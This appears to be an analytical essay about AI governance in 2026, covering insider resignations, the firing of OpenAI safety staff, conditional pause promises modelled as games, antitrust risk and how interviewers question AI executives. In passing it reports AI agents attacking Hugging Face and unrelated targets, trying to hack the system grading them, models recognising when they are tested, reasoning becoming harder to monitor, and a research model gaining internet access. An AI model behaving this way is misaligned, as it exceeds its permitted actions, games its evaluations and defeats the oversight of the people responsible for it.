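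Coxon's message was also simpler and better timed than Sharma's. He wrote that AI developers thought their work could kill everyone this decade. The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him eighteen minutes before his first post, and three AI policy accounts shared the post within fifteen minutes. paddo infers that he gave the newspaper the story in advance, which is normal for anyone who wants to be heard. A planned launch can help start a cascade, but many attract little attention.

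Politicians responded within about 48 hours. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, though according to paddo he had begun drafting it before Coxon resigned. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. New York City's council speaker, Julie Menin, then asked Coxon to testify at a 5 October hearing on proposed AI safeguards (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). Resigning gave him a public platform that few pretraining researchers have while employed.

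### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that OpenAI asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

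OpenAI said an investigation had found that the safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In a statement quoted by ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It also told Forlini (2026), for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but didn't say what they were.

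The researchers gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Each case is different:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote on X. The letter says that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while he was working on it, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
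- Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't monitor. The letter says he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

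All three deny leaking to The Information, which reported in September that OpenAI's Astra model was becoming harder to monitor. They say the leak damaged their own work. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. If OpenAI's rules on outside contacts were unclear or changing, Korbak could have broken one while doing his job in good faith. Wang agrees that she opened the email and disputes only what it implies about her. But OpenAI's claim of a pattern is hard to assess without the details, and the company may not be able to publish them without revealing the information it says it is protecting. The researchers also have reputations to defend. Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence whether OpenAI punished them for raising concerns.

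OpenAI could frighten its remaining staff without intending to. Korbak and colleagues argue that if employees can be suddenly dismissed for conduct that was normal last month, they have to guess what is allowed. Cautious employees would then avoid talking to outside evaluators at all, even in ways the company still permits. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside organisations, to keep its promise to give auditors a place inside the company, and to avoid changes that make models harder to monitor.

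OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when, according to The Decoder, it dismissed two researchers for alleged leaks. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says he had refused to sign the staff letter demanding that OpenAI's board resign, and had written a memo about the company's security. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, warns that this is only Aschenbrenner's side of the story. The two disputes could mean that OpenAI uses confidentiality rules against critics, or that safety researchers break those rules more often because their work involves outsiders. Comparing how OpenAI treats capabilities researchers who share similar information would help show which explanation is right.

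### What insiders know and what they expect

Insiders can observe things that outsiders can't, but much of what they say is prediction rather than observation. The next table separates the two.

| Claim | Who made it | Basis | What could confirm or refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models know when people are testing them | Coxon | He saw it in daily work | Outside evaluators reading the models' reasoning |
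| Executives are more frightened in private | Coxon | He heard them | Other colleagues, or the executives |
| Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence | Hubinger | He leads the relevant work | Anthropic publishing a plan |
| OpenAI's models are getting harder to monitor | Korbak and colleagues | They studied the problem | An audit |
| Racing will lead companies to cut corners | Coxon | Forecast | The companies' later conduct |
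| AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade | Hubinger | Forecast | Nothing that would settle it in time |

The first four claims deserve a good deal of weight, particularly when a second person with access agrees. Pachocki, for instance, has also said that the ability to monitor models' reasoning is "trending in a negative direction", although he and the dismissed researchers were on opposite sides of the dispute. Coxon's remark that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety deserves less weight, because he had been there for only four months and, as a pretraining researcher, might not have known about every safety decision.

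The two forecasts are weaker evidence. Coxon knew how fast models were improving, which helps with predicting the next model but much less with predicting how governments, rivals and superintelligent machines would behave. Giving up his shares is good evidence that he meant his forecast, but it doesn't make the forecast more accurate. Axios wrote that warnings this vague were "impossible to validate or appraise", but considered it reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models.

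### Who gets heard

Suppose a company has 100 researchers, 40 of them very worried about AI. Over a year, 20 of the very worried leave, along with five of the others. A journalist who interviews the 25 who left will find that 80% are very worried, while someone who surveys the 75 who stayed will find that 27% are. Both figures are correct, but neither is close to the original 40%. If the company also punishes critics, most of the 20 very worried researchers who stayed may say nothing, and the staff will seem even less worried.

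In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI after losing confidence in the company, said that departures had severely thinned its group working on AGI safety. Besides Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, Fortune (2024) listed eight of the people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. Some of those who leave with concerns join a competitor, as Leike did when he went to Anthropic.

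This complicates Marks's statement that "AI developers" believe their technology could cause human extinction. He works at Anthropic, which was founded by people worried about AI, so it isn't surprising that he finds its senior staff the most concerned. Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes. Marks's claim about seniority could be true of Anthropic but not of other companies.

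Insiders who stay and speak out are also a selected group. Hubinger could criticise Anthropic's progress under his own name and keep his job, which is to the company's credit. Staff at a stricter company who agree with him may never say so, and outsiders can easily mistake their silence for confidence.

Hirschman worried that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, which deprives it of its best critics. When an AI researcher resigns over safety, it becomes more likely that someone less concerned will decide whether the next model is safe to release. Coxon resigned, but he asked researchers at the companies to consider whether to "put your head down" or to "call for different conditions". They could call for different conditions without quitting, and would have more influence over those conditions if they stayed.

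## Promises to slow down if others do

By the time Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, the heads of several frontier developers had begun to say they would slow down if their rivals did too. This is a conditional commitment, a promise to slow or stop if others verifiably do the same. Someone who makes one can agree with the race argument that stopping alone achieves nothing and still want the race to end.

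A company that promises to slow down "if everyone does" can keep racing without breaking its word as long as one developer anywhere keeps training. It could instead offer to delay its next model by three months, provided that two named rivals did the same and an agreed inspector confirmed it. Those terms specify who must slow down, by how much and who checks, so others could find out if the company broke its promise.

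### Which game are they playing?

Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, and a company that slows down alone gets 0. The best choice depends on what a company gets for racing while its rival slows down.

| A company's choice | Payoff if the rival slows | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 0 |
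| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |
| Race, in an assurance game | 2 | 1 |

If racing alone is worth 4, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better for each company whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both slowed. If racing alone is worth only 2, they are in an assurance game, where the best choice depends on whether each trusts the other to slow. Let p be the chance that the rival slows. Slowing is then worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so slowing is at least as good as racing when p is at least one half. At a 40% chance, slowing is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, while at 60% slowing is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6.

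In July, Axios described the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma. A company in that position has no reason to keep a promise to slow down if its rival does, because once the rival slowed, it would do better by racing. A developer who sincerely makes such a promise must think the companies are in an assurance game, where each prefers to slow down if the others do, or expect somebody to punish companies that break their promises.

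Fear of AI can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, because the winner of a hurried race also has to live with the result. In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley offers illustrative figures for how Dario Amodei might see it. Things have about an 80% chance of going right if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if another company does. Two more assumptions complete the game: the chance is 90% if everyone slows, and Anthropic wins half the time if everyone races, which averages out at 70%. The chance of things going right is then 90% if both companies slow, 80% if Anthropic races alone, 70% if both race and 60% if Anthropic slows alone. These are the payoffs of the assurance game on a different scale, and slowing is again best if the rival is at least 50% likely to slow.

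Another commenter expects Amodei to put the danger at possibly under 1% if Anthropic builds AGI first. Racing while others slow down would then have a 99% chance of going well, which is better than slowing down together, so Anthropic would again face a prisoner's dilemma. Others therefore have less reason to believe a chief executive's offer to slow down when he is more confident that his own company can win safely.

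Companies in an assurance game mainly need inspectors who can confirm that the others have slowed. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspection alone isn't enough, but a penalty can work. A fine of 2 for racing would cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2 and for racing together from 1 to −1, so each company would do better by slowing, whatever its rival did.

### From Davos to the Capitol

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. He said he thought so. Amodei said at the same meeting that he would prefer AI to arrive more slowly, but that American companies couldn't slow down while geopolitical rivals were building the same technology. If the United States stopped selling China advanced chips, he said, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and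 he was confident they could work it out. Any one country could prevent Hassabis's condition from being met, while Amodei's was narrower and included a specific first step for governments.

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios. The company's essay on recursive self-improvement, quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), said "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if Anthropic's leading competitors verifiably did the same. This is closer to a forecast of the company's behaviour than to a promise. Anthropic said a credible pause would require several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what lifts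 it and who adjudicates.

Sam Altman took up the idea in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He told reporters at the Capitol that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI as models become more capable, which he thought was "in everyone's interest". He also said on a podcast that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. Anthropic had been more concerned that developers could lose control of systems that build their own successors.

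### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In June, Anthropic asked for the option to slow down. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei said that the industry must slow down. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense, and he gave two reasons for changing his mind.

The first was speed. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. A later estimate from the evaluators at METR supports him. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR put Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

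The other reason was the Hugging Face attack. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei warned against treating the attack as one company's failure, since milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

Neither reason would be enough by itself, because fast progress is welcome if the models behave well, and developers can cope with some bad behaviour if they have time to correct it.

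Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so they could verify that it was keeping its commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did, but the slowdown still depended on others.

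Altman wrote that day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right," according to *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026). *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Hassabis had agreed by the evening, that Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier, and that neither the US nor the Chinese government joined in. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

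Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Such replies have some value in an assurance game, where each developer is willing to slow down if it expects the others to, because they make a slowdown seem more likely. But Musk's three-word reply didn't commit him to any particular pace, so his rivals had little reason to change their plans.

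### A number of days

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, was more specific. Amodei wants a federal law to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and to let the government stop a company from releasing, training or internally using a dangerous model. He also wants to slow recursive self-improvement by making a developer with a significantly more capable model wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself.

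A waiting period can be easier to check than a general promise to slow down. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies one exact version of a model. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, perhaps 10 at first and 90 later. Training could continue during the wait, because annawang argues that developers would submit fewer versions for testing if they had to stop training as well.

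| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Who must slow | What slowing means | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Hassabis | Every company and country | A pause | Nobody named |
| June | Anthropic | Developers near the frontier, in several countries | A slowdown or temporary pause | The developers check one another |
| July | Altman | Nobody named | "Pacing" | Nobody named |
| September | Amodei | Companies in democracies, then other countries | Limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Evaluators inside each company |
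| November | Amodei | Frontier companies under US law | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build others | A government agency and embedded evaluators |

Over the year, the conditions for slowing down became clearer and easier to meet, but the promised slowdown shrank from a worldwide pause to a wait of two or three months.

### What the companies have done

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a unilateral commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023 the policy had committed the company to pause if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle, whatever other developers did. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. In terms of the game, Anthropic withdrew its offer to accept the payoff of 0 if it had to. This is consistent with believing that a lone pause achieves nothing, and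 it is also what one would expect if the company saw that keeping the promise would soon become expensive.

Amodei still makes one promise that doesn't depend on rivals. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, but writes in Part 2 that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had broken this promise, because only Anthropic can say what it believes.

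OpenAI has paused work several times without waiting for other developers to do the same. Altman said the Hugging Face attack forced the company to pause its model training in July. In August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. The July and September pauses were responses to accidents, so they are weak evidence of whether OpenAI would stop as a precaution. But the September pause shows that a leading developer can survive stopping for eleven days, which makes it harder to argue that no company can risk stopping alone.

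Anthropic's main action so far has been to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up nearly half of its lead.

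Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect the delay to have very little effect on the danger. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days in their model, a figure they think is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Amodei was comparing six weeks with his rivals' schedules, while the forecasters were estimating when dangerous systems would arrive. Both could be right, because a late product can lose customers even if research hardly slows.

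The 14-day wait should do more, because it applies to each new frontier model and the delays add up.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence |
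| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |

The figures for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the others come from Lifland. Amodei had hoped that pacing would provide "an extra year or two", while 126 days is about a third of a year. Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent, and a mistake in that model would affect both.

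Some readers doubted that the delay was a real sacrifice. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on their later training anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose such a trick. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, which suggests investors didn't expect the delay to do much harm. RogerDearnaley was more impressed that the company was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That move could matter more than a six-week delay, and evaluators with the same access as employees could check it.

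### Could a joint slowdown be illegal?

American antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree on a pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. Judges usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause closely resembles one of these. A safety motive may not help. When an association of engineers argued that competing on price would endanger public safety, the Supreme Court called the defence "a frontal assault" on the Act's basic policy.

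The legal risk of a promise to pause depends on how the promise is designed. In a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause similar models until the danger has been dealt with. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but a formal contract is much riskier. Commitment, verification and penalties would make the pause believable, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

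Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that their complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman said two days later that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs cite both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The executives could answer that they had merely expressed the same opinion. If that is true, there is no agreement to slow down for the plaintiffs to challenge or the public to rely on.

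Legislation would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with one another. Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to act soon, and suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance on safety agreements in the meantime. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The antitrust objection is therefore strong against a private pact but weak against the waiting period in Part 2, which the law would require.

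### What if China doesn't slow down?

Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If they slowed down by two years and China kept its pace, China would end up at least a year ahead. The lead he estimates is therefore too short to provide the year or two he wants to gain, unless China also slows or falls further behind.

Amodei hopes to make China fall further behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Part 2 supports three bills meant to restrain China, and agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. RogerDearnaley adds that Chinese companies depend partly on distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. American companies have made this harder. A developer that relies on distillation would also slow down somewhat if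 the models it copies improved more slowly.

Lifland doubts that this will be enough. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, and will therefore probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

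Much of this disagreement is about how long alignment will take. If another six months of careful work would make superintelligence safe, the United States could slow down for that long and still be ahead of China. If it takes ten years, export controls are very unlikely to hold China back that long, and an agreement becomes necessary, however hard it is to get.

### Who should set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but doesn't think Amodei should design the rules. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, that Anthropic could revise them whenever they got in its way, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling the company's shares to the public.

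Karpf's best argument is that evaluators invited by Anthropic would lack the power of the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, to whom Amodei compares them. Banks have to accept those supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who earned $80,000 would be tempted to apply for one, and might hesitate to criticise a future employer.

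Part 2 addresses some of this criticism. Under the law Amodei proposes, a company could not send the evaluators away, and the government could block a model. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, Karpf is right that inspection without penalties will fail. But if they are in an assurance game, even evaluators without legal powers would help, as long as rivals trusted their reports. The law alone would not solve the pay problem, and Amodei's company would still have helped write it.

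Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects more broadly that no one voted for the attempt to build AGI and that people wouldn't if they had the chance. Amodei had written the day before that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Yet every condition in the table of promises concerns what companies or countries do, and none requires the public's consent. The 2025 statement on superintelligence did require public consent, but the heads of the leading companies didn't sign it.

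A waiting period set by law would give the public some control, because elected representatives could extend it from 60 days to two years or ban the work. If they chose a pace that Amodei thought was too slow, their decision would test his commitment to democratic control.

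## How interviewers and commentators question developers

In answer to an interviewer's question at Davos, Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause if everyone else paused too. Asking what he would do if one small company refused would have shown how much his support meant in practice. The public learns much of what developers think through exchanges like this, so it matters how much the questioner knows, how long the conversation lasts, and whether the developer can change the subject.

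### From the podcast studio to the Senate

Podcasters have the most time to question developers. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel (2026) questioned Anthropic's chief executive for 142 minutes. He had interviewed Amodei three years earlier and knew his essays well enough to quote them to him. However, a podcaster can't make a guest answer, and a guest who dislikes the questions doesn't have to come back. Patel also earns some of his money from the industry he covers, since his sponsors include Labelbox, which prepares training data for AI developers.

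News organisations depend on developers for early information. Axios received Amodei's 38-page essay *The Adolescence of Technology* before he published it. Its reporters had time to read the essay properly, but Amodei got to choose who would introduce it to the public. Early access also gives reporters a reason to be polite about an essay if they hope to receive later ones in advance.

Broadcast interviews reach people who would never listen to a two-hour podcast, and they favor sentences that work as headlines. The day after he published his essay on pacing, Amodei said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks. The accusation is serious, but nobody can check it without knowing which companies he meant and what they said.

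Interviewers who don't specialise in AI can ask basic questions that a specialist might be embarrassed to ask. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) began by asking Daniel Kokotajlo what superintelligence would mean for ordinary people and when Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, would be fully operational. Kokotajlo had already left OpenAI, so he had no employer to protect.

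Policy forums let more people ask questions but give each person less time. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, held in March 2025, the think tank's president, Mike Froman, talked to Amodei for about thirty minutes before taking questions from an audience of around 150 people in the hall and 350 online. Some questioners knew the subject well, but each could ask only one question and had no chance to object to the answer.

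Legislators can compel people to attend, and lying to them under oath is a crime, but hearings leave little time for questions. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) reproduces a Senate hearing from May 2023 in which each senator had seven minutes to question three witnesses. Senators also meet experts in private. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported plans for a bipartisan session that September with Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Senators can admit ignorance more easily in private, but the public can't check what the experts tell them.

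### Musk and Altman in court

Courts have the most power to press a witness. Lawyers can obtain documents in advance, ask questions for hours, and produce an old email that contradicts an answer. In the spring of 2026, Elon Musk and Sam Altman both testified in Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission.

The trial produced little evidence about how dangerous AI is, because the judge tried to keep the subject out. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, according to ABC News. The Mendocino Voice reported that she rejected much of OpenAI's attempt to exclude the testimony of Musk's expert, Stuart Russell, but barred him from giving an opinion on the likelihood of catastrophe or extinction. The jury therefore never heard an expert answer the question that journalists most often ask developers. Other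 dangers still came up, including job losses, misinformation and emotional dependence on chatbots, according to The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*.

*Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* describes how OpenAI's lawyer showed Musk documents that contradicted his testimony. Musk also admitted that he didn't know what "safety cards" were, although his own AI company issues them. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), an OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk's plan for AGI on safety grounds.

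Musk has warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, so the insult bears on whether he is sincere. It is weak evidence that he is insincere, because an impatient man may insult someone who slows him down even if he shares that person's fears. It is better evidence of how he treated a safety objection that got in his way, though the witness worked for the company Musk was suing.

Altman had to defend OpenAI's change to a for-profit structure, which he argued was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He said the accusation that the company had tried to steal a charity was difficult even to "wrap my head around." The jury sided with OpenAI on Musk's legal claims, but its verdict did not settle whether either man would put safety ahead of money.

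Even a cross-examiner can struggle to get a direct answer. SFist (2026) reported that when OpenAI's lawyer complained that it was hard to get concise answers from Musk, the judge replied, "That is the challenge you have."

### Five questions

Interviewers repeatedly ask developers how likely a bad outcome is, how it would happen, why they continue their work, what would make them stop, and who gave them the right to do it. Developers may answer directly, narrow the question by answering a smaller one within it, or deflect it by discussing something related. Talking about benefits is the deflection that best suits this industry, because benefits such as a cure for cancer are pleasant to discuss and could really happen.

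| Question | Real example | What Amodei did |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is it? | Froman asked whether AI would make people more productive or leave them on the sofa living on a basic income | Turned to benefits, then gave a partial answer |
| By what mechanism? | Patel asked how a world full of AI systems, some of them misaligned, could stay stable | Narrowed it to the near future, then said he didn't know |
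| Why continue? | An audience member at the Council on Foreign Relations asked how he weighs AI's effects on society against building a commercial product | Deflected |
| What would make you stop? | Froman asked at which of Anthropic's safety levels the risk becomes existential | Narrowed it to the next level |
| Who gave you the right? | Patel asked whether a leading company or country should decide which governments are allowed | Narrowed it after Patel quoted his own essay |

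All five answers are Amodei's. This makes it easier to compare the questions, but other developers may respond differently.

Froman's question about jobs eventually got the fullest answer. Amodei first said that the future would be "a really complicated mix" of the two possibilities. He then returned to an earlier question to talk about curing cancer, Alzheimer's disease and depression, before saying that he had "a fair amount of concern" about jobs and that AI would eventually be able to do everything people do. He gave no odds for either outcome, though a few minutes earlier he had volunteered that he was 70 or 80 per cent confident that AI as capable as a Nobel Prize winner in many fields would arrive within two to four years.

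Patel's question about mechanism was harder, because he asked how things could go well once almost anyone can build powerful AI. Amodei first said that the few companies building it now should all work on alignment and block help with biological weapons. He agreed that this would not solve the long-term problem, for which he wanted "some architecture of governance". Patel objected that if checks and balances can't contain many powerful AI systems, they may not be able to contain people with the same technology either. Amodei suggested that governments might have to work together and that people might have to ask AI systems for advice, then said, "I don't know." That answer is useful because he is building the technology, and a shorter interview would probably have ended before he gave it.

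Adem Bunkeddeko, an audience member, asked the question about commercial pressure. Amodei replied at length about the public's lack of awareness, which he said keeps him up at night, and about how people might find meaning without work. He didn't mention his company's need to make money. He had a good answer available in the "race to the top", which he had explained to Lex Fridman four months earlier. But Bunkeddeko had no chance to follow up, and Froman moved on to someone else.

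In one question about stopping, Froman asked at what level the risk is existential, how anyone will know when a model reaches level three, and whether it is possible to go back. Amodei explained that a level-three model could help an unskilled person do work with biological weapons that would otherwise take a doctorate in virology. He said this might raise the number of people able to do such work from tens of thousands to tens of millions. But level three calls for stronger safeguards, not for stopping, and he said Anthropic expected to be able to sell such models safely. Asking three questions at once lets a guest choose among them, and Amodei never said which level was existential.

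Executives may also avoid some versions of this question more than others. Geoffrey Irving, a former safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Tom Reed that no head of an AI company wants to hear the argument for slowing down unilaterally. "They only want to do the non-unilateral things," he said. If he is right, interviewers will learn more by asking what a company would do if nobody else stopped, since executives will usually say yes when asked whether they would stop if everyone else did.

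Thompson, a journalist who interviewed Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, asked what right any private business has to build something for profit that its executives think might be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Amodei tends to agree with people who ask this. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports Amodei's warning that a small group of AI leaders, including himself, should not be in charge of the technology's future. Agreeing with the criticism makes it hard for an interviewer to argue further, but it leaves the same people in charge. A better follow-up would be to ask Amodei which decision he would hand over first, and to whom.

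### Senator Blumenthal's misreading

In his opening statement at the 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that his biggest nightmare about AI was the loss of millions of jobs. He later read Altman a sentence that Altman had written in 2015, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on" jobs, then asked him what his biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the concern about employment.

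Altman had not been writing about jobs. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, just after the sentence Blumenthal read, he compares machine intelligence with an engineered virus. He thought such a virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to "destroy every human in the universe", which he thought machine intelligence could do.

He didn't correct the senator. He said that AI would significantly affect jobs, but that the effect was hard to predict. He called GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, "a tool, not a creature" and said it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs. He finished by saying he was very optimistic about how great the jobs of the future would be. He answered the question about employment but not the one about his nightmare, and he discussed a product OpenAI was already selling instead of a hypothetical superhuman machine.

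The other two witnesses then also spoke about jobs. One of them, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, ended his turn by saying that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is", and that it was relevant to find out. Blumenthal invited Altman to respond.

Altman's second answer was much broader. He said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he added. He still didn't mention extinction. Blumenthal thanked him, and the next senator began with a different subject, Altman's upbringing in St. Louis.

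Altman's defenders can point out that Blumenthal did ask about jobs, that contradicting a committee chairman in public is awkward, and that a witness who starts talking about the end of humanity may lose the senators' attention. Altman also told the senators plainly that the risks were large. But he signed the statement on extinction later that month.

The oath made no difference, because nothing Altman said about jobs was clearly false, and a witness risks prosecution for lying but not for leaving a questioner's mistake uncorrected. Blumenthal chose the right quotation but weakened his question by suggesting what it meant. If he had read the sentence and asked only "What did you mean?", Altman would have had to explain it himself. Marcus improved the answer because he knew the subject well enough to notice what was missing and had no reason to spare Altman's feelings.

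### Patel and Amodei on autocracy

Patel had more time to question Amodei in their February 2026 interview. Near the end, he asked why the United States and China shouldn't both have a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei first argued that nuclear deterrence is stable because each side knows the other could destroy it. With AI, he said, each side might believe it had a 90% chance of winning a fight. They can't both be right, but he argued that a fight is much more likely if they both believe it.

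Patel objected that this was an argument against anyone sharing AI with anyone. Amodei said AI would spread eventually, then raised his other concern, that governments would use it to oppress their own people. He wanted democracies to have the "stronger hand" when countries negotiate the rules for a world with powerful AI.

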